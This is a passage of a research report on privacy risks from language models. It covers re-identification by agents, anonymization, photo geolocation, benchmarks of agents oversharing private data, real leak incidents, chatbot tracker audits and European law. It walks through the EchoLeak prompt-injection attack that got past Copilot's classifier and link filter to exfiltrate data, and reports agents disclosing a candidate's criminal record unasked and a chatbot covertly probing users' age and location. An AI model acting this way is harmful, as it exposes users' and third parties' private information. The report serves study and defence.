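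They also accept that the recall figures may be too high, because people who link their accounts openly are probably easier to find than people who are hiding. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply to real attacks. Even if it does, precision would fall, because there would be fewer right guesses for the same number of wrong ones.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, so the correct names were known. The five best of 15 model configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. For the six strongest configurations with web search, answers that the model marked as high-confidence were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker can tell which names to trust. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the people without any search, using what they had learned in training.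 Wen and Li acknowledge that people who hold public question-and-answer sessions and link to their own websites are much easier to find than most.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes linked records to named people even during harmless tasks, though they did so more often when asked to.

### Why removing names is not enough

Standard anonymization software masks names, addresses, dates and similar items. The comment about the hook turn contains nothing it would mask. When Staab and colleagues ran a commercial tool over their Reddit comments, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86% to 55%, even though the tool had removed every place name it detected. The tool helped most when an author had stated the fact outright.

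Wen and Li saw the same thing when models tried to identify people. They took 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the interviewee and masked the named entities, which changed 0.42% of the characters. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, but in 85.3% of the interviews at least one model still identified the person. Details such as a job, a project and a span of years can identify someone in combination, even if none of them would alone.

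Language models can also find and rewrite such clues. In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) had one model guess the writer's attributes and another edit the passages that revealed them, then repeated the process on the edited text. After three rounds, the attacker's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 45.3%.

A newer method, AURA, uses web search to find which details could identify the speaker. It masks those passages and writes several replacements, then chooses among them by how much they reveal and how much useful content they keep. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested it on 53 real interviews whose subjects an agent had already identified. Depending on the attacking model, 26 to 40 people remained identifiable after ordinary name removal, 10 to 12 after the earlier model-based method, and 0 to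 7 after AURA. The best versions of AURA kept 72% to 76% of the information that the team had marked as useful for research. Better attackers could still identify more people later, because published transcripts can't be recalled.

Another option is to instruct the model not to identify anyone. In Wen and Li's test, this cut average accuracy to 21.6%, the lowest of any defence they tried. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already retrieved it, and 58% of the answers without a name still described the person in detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody but retrieved the right name for 62% of the interviews. An attacker who runs an open-weight model can leave the instruction out.

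### Locating photographs

Road markings, signs and vegetation can reveal where someone took a photograph. *Not Where You Think* (2026) describes an attack that used Gemini 3 Flash to place 25.7% of test images within 1 km of their true location and 58.5% within 25 km. With GPT-5-mini, the figures were 17.0% and 48.4%. Gemini's median error was 9 km, but much larger errors on some images raised its mean error to 521 km.

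Researchers need images with known locations for such tests. *Where on Earth?* (2025) used public items that ended by revealing the location, stripped the location data from the files, and excluded anything with personally identifying information. This method is responsible but leaves out the photographs that matter most for privacy. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment closer to the real risk, in which OpenAI's o3 located 50 private selfies far more accurately than non-experts did.

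### Contextual integrity in five parts

An assistant that manages someone's affairs has to pass on private information to be useful, so a test can't count every disclosure as a leak. Contextual integrity describes a flow of information by five parameters. Take an assistant that knows its user has epilepsy:

| Parameter | Acceptable | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user's assistant | The user's assistant |
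| Recipient | A clinic | The user's employer |
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Type of information | Epilepsy diagnosis | Epilepsy diagnosis |
| Condition of transmission | In confidence, for treatment | Unasked, to explain an absence |

Changing any parameter can change whether sharing the information is appropriate. The assistant may reasonably tell the employer that the user is "off sick until Monday", which is a different type of information from the diagnosis. If the user asks the assistant to request safer duties, the condition for sharing has changed, and disclosing the diagnosis to the employer may be appropriate. A filter that blocks the word "epilepsy" would wrongly withhold the diagnosis both from the clinic and from the request for safer duties.

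### Judging a disclosure and making one

Researchers began testing language models against this theory in 2024. On the four-tier ConfAIde benchmark, GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time. PrivacyLens asked models whether a disclosure was acceptable and had them take the next action in a simulated task. Most of these early scenarios contained very little information, often a single secret.

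Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, gave models much more personal information. They invented ten people with an average of 147 attributes each, put the attributes in an assistant's memory, and asked it to write messages to landlords, doctors, loan officers and others. They measured the share of attributes that the model disclosed at least once where it should not have (violations) and the share of necessary facts that it included (completeness).

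GPT-5 supplied the answer key by judging whether each attribute should be disclosed in each task. It did so in the role of three people, one protective of privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned, with ten samples for each, and the team used only unanimous verdicts. When GPT-5 then wrote the messages, it disclosed 25.1% of the attributes in at least one task where its verdict had been unanimously against disclosure. It could evidently recognize these disclosures as wrong when asked about them one at a time, but it still made them when writing a message.

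The 25.1% is cumulative over more than 40 tasks with five attempts at each. After one task and one attempt, the rate was 0.1%, so the cumulative figure is a reasonable guide to months of use but a poor guide to any single message. The models varied widely. GPT-4o had a violation rate of 14.8% but included only 44% of the necessary facts, while Qwen-3 32B had a rate of 69.1% and included 58%. Stricter privacy instructions made GPT-5 leak less but also leave out more of what the recipient needed.

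*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticizes the data set because many memories make sense only alongside others and a large share of the labels is missing, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some of the missing labels may be deliberate omissions, since Mireshghallah and colleagues left every disputed case unlabelled.

Training may work better than instructions. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a training method that kept a small model's violations below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the untrained version. But training for other purposes can weaken privacy protection. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model fine-tuned to be helpful may start volunteering irrelevant details from memory, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

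### Agents that leak by poor judgement

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested current agents on 936 office tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Google Docs and eight other environments. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on job candidates to email to a manager. The agent has to read the candidates' files, one of which includes a background check with a misdemeanour from 2017. GPT-6 Astra put the misdemeanour in the email, although nobody had asked for the criminal record and there was no attacker.

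The table gives results for six of the 12 agents, with the software that connects each model to its tools in brackets.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenClaw) | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (OpenClaw) | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google ADK) | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
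| Kimi K3 (OpenClaw) | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google ADK) | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are far higher than anyone should expect in an ordinary office, because Guo and colleagues reworded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only those that had made another agent leak. The differences between agents are more informative. All of them completed nearly every task, so the careful ones did not avoid leaks by failing tasks. The 11-point gap between the two Claude Opus 5 agents shows that the software around a model also affects how often it leaks.

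Agents protected obviously sensitive data best. On average they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 84.7% of personal preferences. The last figure may be high partly because some labels are debatable. A human checker agreed with 94.3% of the protected labels in a sample of 50 tasks, but thought hotel staff could reasonably hear some of a guest's preferences.

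An agent can also have a low leak rate because it refuses tasks. Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 computer-use agents in *Capable but Careless* and recalculated their leak rates over only the scenarios in which they acted. GPT-5.4 had refused 41.9% of scenarios, which made its original leak rate lower than its rate when it acted. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 1.7% and still ranked best on disclosure. The two most useful agents, both Gemini models, ranked last.

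Nearly all of this work uses invented people, which protects real people's privacy and lets researchers plant a known secret and check exactly where it goes. As with the extraction experiments, the resulting rates are better for comparing models than for estimating how often real users suffer a leak, because the researchers choose how many secrets to plant and how strongly the task encourages a leak. Experiments in which models play the people are even less realistic. Staab and colleagues used GPT-4 both as a chatbot that secretly tried to learn its users' age, sex and home town and as the users, who were instructed not to reveal them. The chatbot guessed right 59.2% of the time. Real people might be more suspicious, or they might just answer the question. In the conversations simulated in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026), the model playing the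 holder of a secret sometimes told others who had no right to it, which is good evidence about how models behave but very weak evidence about how humans do.

### Prompt injection

An agent that otherwise handles private information appropriately could still leak it by following instructions from the wrong person. A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. Prompt injection exploits this weakness.

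*EchoLeak* (2025) analyses an injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. An outside attacker with no access to Copilot sent the employee a specially written email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something sensitive, its answer included an image whose web address contained the sensitive data. Loading the image sent that address, and the data in it, out of the company without the employee clicking on anything. The attack got past Copilot's classifier for detecting injections, its filter for external links, and browser rules against loading content from unapproved sites.

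EchoLeak shows that this kind of theft was possible in a widely used product, but a single flaw is not enough to estimate how often such attacks succeed. The leak rates for current agents in the table above don't measure this either, because those tasks involved no attacker.

### Limiting access and permissions

The simplest defence against both kinds of leak is to give the assistant less information. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added irrelevant private facts to GPT-5's memory and kept the necessary ones constant, violations rose steadily and completeness did not change. Withholding irrelevant facts should therefore reduce leaks without making the assistant less useful, provided that the facts a task needs can be identified in advance.

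That is harder for agents. Guo and colleagues deliberately placed each protected fact in a document that the agent would read to do its job, as in the recruiter's files, so blocking the document would stop the agent from completing the task. Removing the sensitive passage or checking the outgoing message could work in principle, because the team had confirmed that the permitted facts were enough to complete every task.

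Restricting tools has a more obvious drawback, which is that the assistant can do less. The EchoLeak attack needed Copilot to read a stranger's email, read private files, and produce output that could carry data outside. Removing any one of these abilities would have stopped the attack, but an assistant that ignores strangers' email would be of little use to a sales team. An agent that drafts messages and waits for approval keeps most of its usefulness and would give the recruiter a chance to delete the mention of the misdemeanour, but this safeguard depends on the recruiter reading every draft to the end.

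## Incidents, live services and regulators' findings

Several groups collect records of real events, which should show better than experiments how often people's private information gets out. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which gathers public reports of harms and near-harms involving AI. By March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

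### What the incident collections count

The database's website shows 988 of its incidents classified under the MIT scheme. Of these, 76 are in domain 2, which combines privacy (2.1) with security (2.2), so at most 76 are in 2.1. *RiskNet* (2026) applies the same scheme to a separate collection of incidents drawn from news and gives a figure for 2.1 alone.

| Subdomain | AI Incident Database | RiskNet |
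|---|---|---|
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 25.6% | 19.8% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 19.5% | 11.8% |
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 11.6% | at most 5.9% |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | at most 8.5% | 18.2% |
| 2.1 and 2.2 together | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| 2.1 alone | at most 7.7% | 5.9% |

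If domain 2 incidents in the AI Incident Database are split between subdomains in the same proportions as in RiskNet, about 30 of the database's 988 incidents (3%) belong to 2.1. This is a rough guess, because the two collections differ so much elsewhere. Either way, privacy is a much smaller part of recorded incidents than one would expect from the published frameworks, more than half of which mention it.

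A language model classifies the incidents in the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version in which Claude Sonnet summarized the reports on each incident, chose a domain, subdomain and causal codes, and rated the severity of harm in a separate step. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of the severity ratings were one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents, now uses the tool. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the tracker, reports in a forthcoming article that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. Even with good average agreement, the tool could often confuse subdomains 2.1 and 2.2, whose definitions overlap.

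The larger problem is that most incidents never reach a database. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those get submitted. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones. Privacy leaks are probably missed more often than most other harms, because a person whose phone number a chatbot gives to a stranger will usually never know, while someone who appears in a deepfake video has a fair chance of hearing about it.

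Companies' own reports look very different. Wanyoike (2025), in *AI-related types of incidents reported by organizations in the past two years*, reproduces figures from the AI Index Report 2025 that put privacy violations at 55%, just behind adversarial attacks at 56%. These percentages overlap, so they are not comparable with the shares in the table, but they suggest that organizations know about many privacy failures that never become news.

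Two studies looked more closely at cases from the AIAAIC repository, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies. In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!* (2023), Lee and colleagues analyzed 321 cases, starting from a taxonomy of privacy harms that the legal scholar Daniel Solove published in 2006. For each case, they asked whether AI had created the privacy risk, made an existing one worse, or changed nothing important. They identified 12 kinds of risk, many of which the MIT scheme places outside 2.1. It puts sexual deepfakes under 4.3 and mass surveillance under 4.1. Software that claims to read a person's character from their face is also outside 2.1, which covers inferences only if they are correct. A count of incidents under 2.1 therefore leaves out much of what specialists consider a privacy harm.

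*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) covers 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024. It attributes many of them to poor organizational decisions and failure to comply with the law, and finds that developers disclosed few of them. The study deliberately groups privacy and ethics together, so its findings on causes cannot be assigned to subdomain 2.1 alone. It also acknowledges that incidents inside companies are underrepresented, so the causes it found are those visible to outsiders.

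### How information got out in known cases

In spring 2023 Samsung allowed staff in its semiconductor business to use ChatGPT. Within weeks, Korean media reported three cases of employees pasting in confidential material, two involving source code and one a meeting transcript. The material left Samsung's control as soon as they sent it. Samsung worried that it might later reach other users and later banned such tools, but there is no public evidence that the model ever repeated the material.

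On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. The company traced the fault to an open-source library that fetched stored user data. If someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in a queue, and the next person's request could receive it. During one nine-hour period the bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses, billing addresses and last four card digits of 1.2% of active paying subscribers.

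In 2025, design faults in the sharing features of two chatbots, rather than bugs, exposed users' conversations. ChatGPT users who created a link to a conversation could tick a box that made it discoverable by search engines, but people misunderstood the box. *Fast Company* found about 4,500 of these conversations through Google, some of them very personal, and OpenAI withdrew the option. *Forbes* then reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok. Grok's design fault was worse because its share button published conversations without a clear warning.

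In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found that 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, had left a cloud storage container open to the internet. The container held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (Tech Times UK, 2026). *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a slightly higher total. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious outsider copied any of the files.

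Carelessly configured servers are common. OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) describes research that found hundreds of language-model servers and databases exposing emails, financial records and access keys. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints and found the kind of login check they looked for on only 2% of them. An exposed endpoint does not necessarily hold anyone's data, and a VPN company has an interest in alarming figures.

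Researchers sometimes find a flaw before anyone is known to have exploited it. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's website that let an attacker hide code in a public conversation. Anyone who opened the link while logged in could have exposed all their private chats to the attacker. The researchers tested the flaw only on their own accounts. OpenAI fixed it on 26 October 2026, eight days after the researchers reported it.

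In these cases, people pasted in secrets, software mixed up replies, buttons published too much, and a company left its storage open. None of them depended on a model memorizing anything. The same things happen to services without AI, but they are more serious with chatbots because people tell chatbots so much.

These are prominent cases, not a random sample, and leaks of memorized data are especially likely to go unrecorded. An extraction attack looks like ordinary chatbot use, and the person whose data is extracted does not see it happen. The attacks on ChatGPT described earlier show that such leaks are possible in a commercial service, so their absence from the news is weak evidence that they are rare. Still, research effort is poorly matched to known harm. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) sorts 1,322 papers on AI privacy by the type of incident they address and argues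 that memorization gets too much attention compared with other routes.

Whether these cases belong in 2.1 depends on the role of the security weakness. The Samsung case and the shared chats fit 2.1, whose definition includes "unexpected or unauthorized sharing". The flaw in ChatGPT's website fits 2.2, because an attacker would have had to exploit it. The March 2023 bug was a software fault that exposed data without an attacker, so 2.1 fits better. The 302.ai exposure could go in either. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), which mapped AI companies' vulnerability policies to the MIT scheme, put data leakage and information disclosure in 2.1 and system vulnerabilities in 2.2, but allowed an item to have more than one label. Incident databases would lose less information if they also allowed multiple labels.

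### Audits of live services

In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) audited the websites of 42 chatbots in May 2026, 25 of them general-purpose and 17 for education, health or law. They opened accounts, submitted set prompts, moved between conversations and recorded everything the browser sent out. Twenty-one platforms sent conversation titles to third-party trackers, and nine sent the user's prompt word for word. Both totals count iAsk twice, once for each of its two modes, so the numbers of separate services are 20 and eight.

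Most of these leaks happen because a chatbot usually turns the user's prompt into a short page title, which analytics and advertising scripts can read. These scripts read page titles routinely because on a shop's website the title is only a product name, but a chatbot's page title may summarize somebody's illness. You.com also put the whole prompt in the web address, which trackers read too. On two other sites, a Microsoft tool that records how visitors use a page copied the prompt from the text box.

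The trackers often identify the user as well. On 15 of the 21 platforms, one company received both the conversation content and the user's email address, though some platforms scrambled (hashed) the address first. On eight of these, the content and address arrived together or with a shared identifier, so the company could link them with certainty. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and the email address in the same request to Meta and to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

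Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie request and connected from the eastern United States, so people who refuse cookies or live under stricter laws might have less data exposed. The audit recorded only what left the browser, and cannot show whether a tracking company read, kept or used it. The leaks are easy to fix. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers during the study, and TheLawGPT changed its settings after the researchers wrote to it. Users can also block the tracking scripts, and platforms could give conversations vaguer titles.

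A browser audit can't follow a prompt once it reaches a company's servers. To detect leaks beyond that point, Moore (2026) planted about two million fake secrets in prompts for *Three breaches, endless leaks*, a study for the security company Dragos. According to Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, each secret, such as a password or the key to an empty cloud account, went to one provider in one prompt. Moore controlled the systems that the secrets appeared to open, so any attempt to use one showed which provider had leaked it.

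KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that attackers used secrets contained in prompts sent to three providers, which had not known of the breaches. Some of the prompts were sent with a "zero data retention" setting, under which the provider was supposed to keep no copy. OpenRouter, which passes customers' prompts to many providers, has since removed three of them.

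A used secret is very strong evidence of a breach, because nobody could have guessed it. Thieves may also have stolen secrets they never used, so the test's count of three breached providers is a minimum, and the results do not give the share of prompts that thieves read. They do show that a customer cannot rely on a privacy setting that only the provider can check.

### What regulators found

Regulators can demand internal records that journalists and auditors cannot see. On 30 March 2023, ten days after the ChatGPT bug, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about this use, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to training, and an age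 check.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on similar grounds and for failing to notify it of the March 2023 bug. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome reportedly annulled the decision in March 2026. The fine therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI's training broke the law. The annulment doesn't prove that the training was legal either, because a court can overturn a decision without ruling that the conduct was lawful.

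In July 2023, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the same bug had affected 687 users in the country, and fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (less than $3,000) for reporting the leak late. The count is more useful than the fine because news coverage rarely includes a verified number of victims.

In April 2025 the Korean commission announced that the Chinese company DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud business owned by ByteDance, without their consent. DeepSeek had stopped the transfers by then. A year later, Bekos and colleagues recorded DeepSeek's website sending conversation titles and email addresses to ByteDance through an analytics script. This shows that stopping one flow of data to a company can leave another in place. It does not show that DeepSeek defied the commission, because the researchers tested from the United States with cookies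 accepted.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

European regulators disagree about whether a model itself, as distinct from its training data and outputs, contains personal data. If it does, storing or sharing the model needs a legal basis under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and people may have a right to have their data erased from it.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models do not store personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and turns it into numerical weights that describe how tokens relate to one another. No single weight contains information about an identifiable person, it said, and the model assembles a name afresh each time it produces one. The authority accepted that outputs can contain personal data, but it did not think extraction attacks changed a model's legal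 status, because they may take more effort than anyone is legally expected to make.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data, intentionally or not, through queries. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The board's examples of relevant tests include membership inference, model inversion and regurgitation of training data.

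| Question | Hamburg authority | European Data Protection Board |
|---|---|---|
| Does storing the model count as processing personal data? | No | Yes, unless the model is anonymous |
| Where do people's rights apply? | To inputs and outputs | To the model too, if it is not anonymous |
| Does unlawful training affect later use of the model? | No | It may, if personal data remains in the model |

The board's approach fits the experimental evidence better than Hamburg's. Like a model, a compressed file contains no readable names, but it is not anonymous if anyone can unpack it. Hamburg's point about effort is stronger for some data than for others. The $200 attack on ChatGPT hardly took disproportionate effort, but models are so unlikely to output some memorized text that nobody could extract it. The board gives no figure for "insignificant", so a developer cannot know in advance how many failed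 attacks are enough.

Neither position prohibits training on personal data. The board accepts that a developer may rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not require consent. The developer has to name a lawful interest, show that pursuing it requires the data, and weigh it against the rights of the people concerned. This weighing includes what those people could reasonably expect, so using a private conversation is harder to justify than using a published article. If the training was unlawful, an authority can fine the developer or order it to delete some or all of the training data, or even the model.

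Hamburg would let a company answer an erasure request by deleting the source data and filtering the person's details out of the model's outputs. The board might not consider this enough, particularly if the company publishes the model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the filter. The company would then need to retrain the model or show that unlearning had worked.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would count as personal data for an organization only if it had means reasonably likely to identify the person. The proposal would also confirm that legitimate interests can cover developing and operating AI, and would allow some sensitive data, such as health details, to remain in training sets and models where removing it would take disproportionate effort. In February 2026 the board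 and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data. The changes need approval from the European Parliament and the member states. The new definition could move the law towards Hamburg's conclusion, because a company that holds a model but has no realistic way to identify anyone from it could argue that the GDPR does not apply to the model in its hands.
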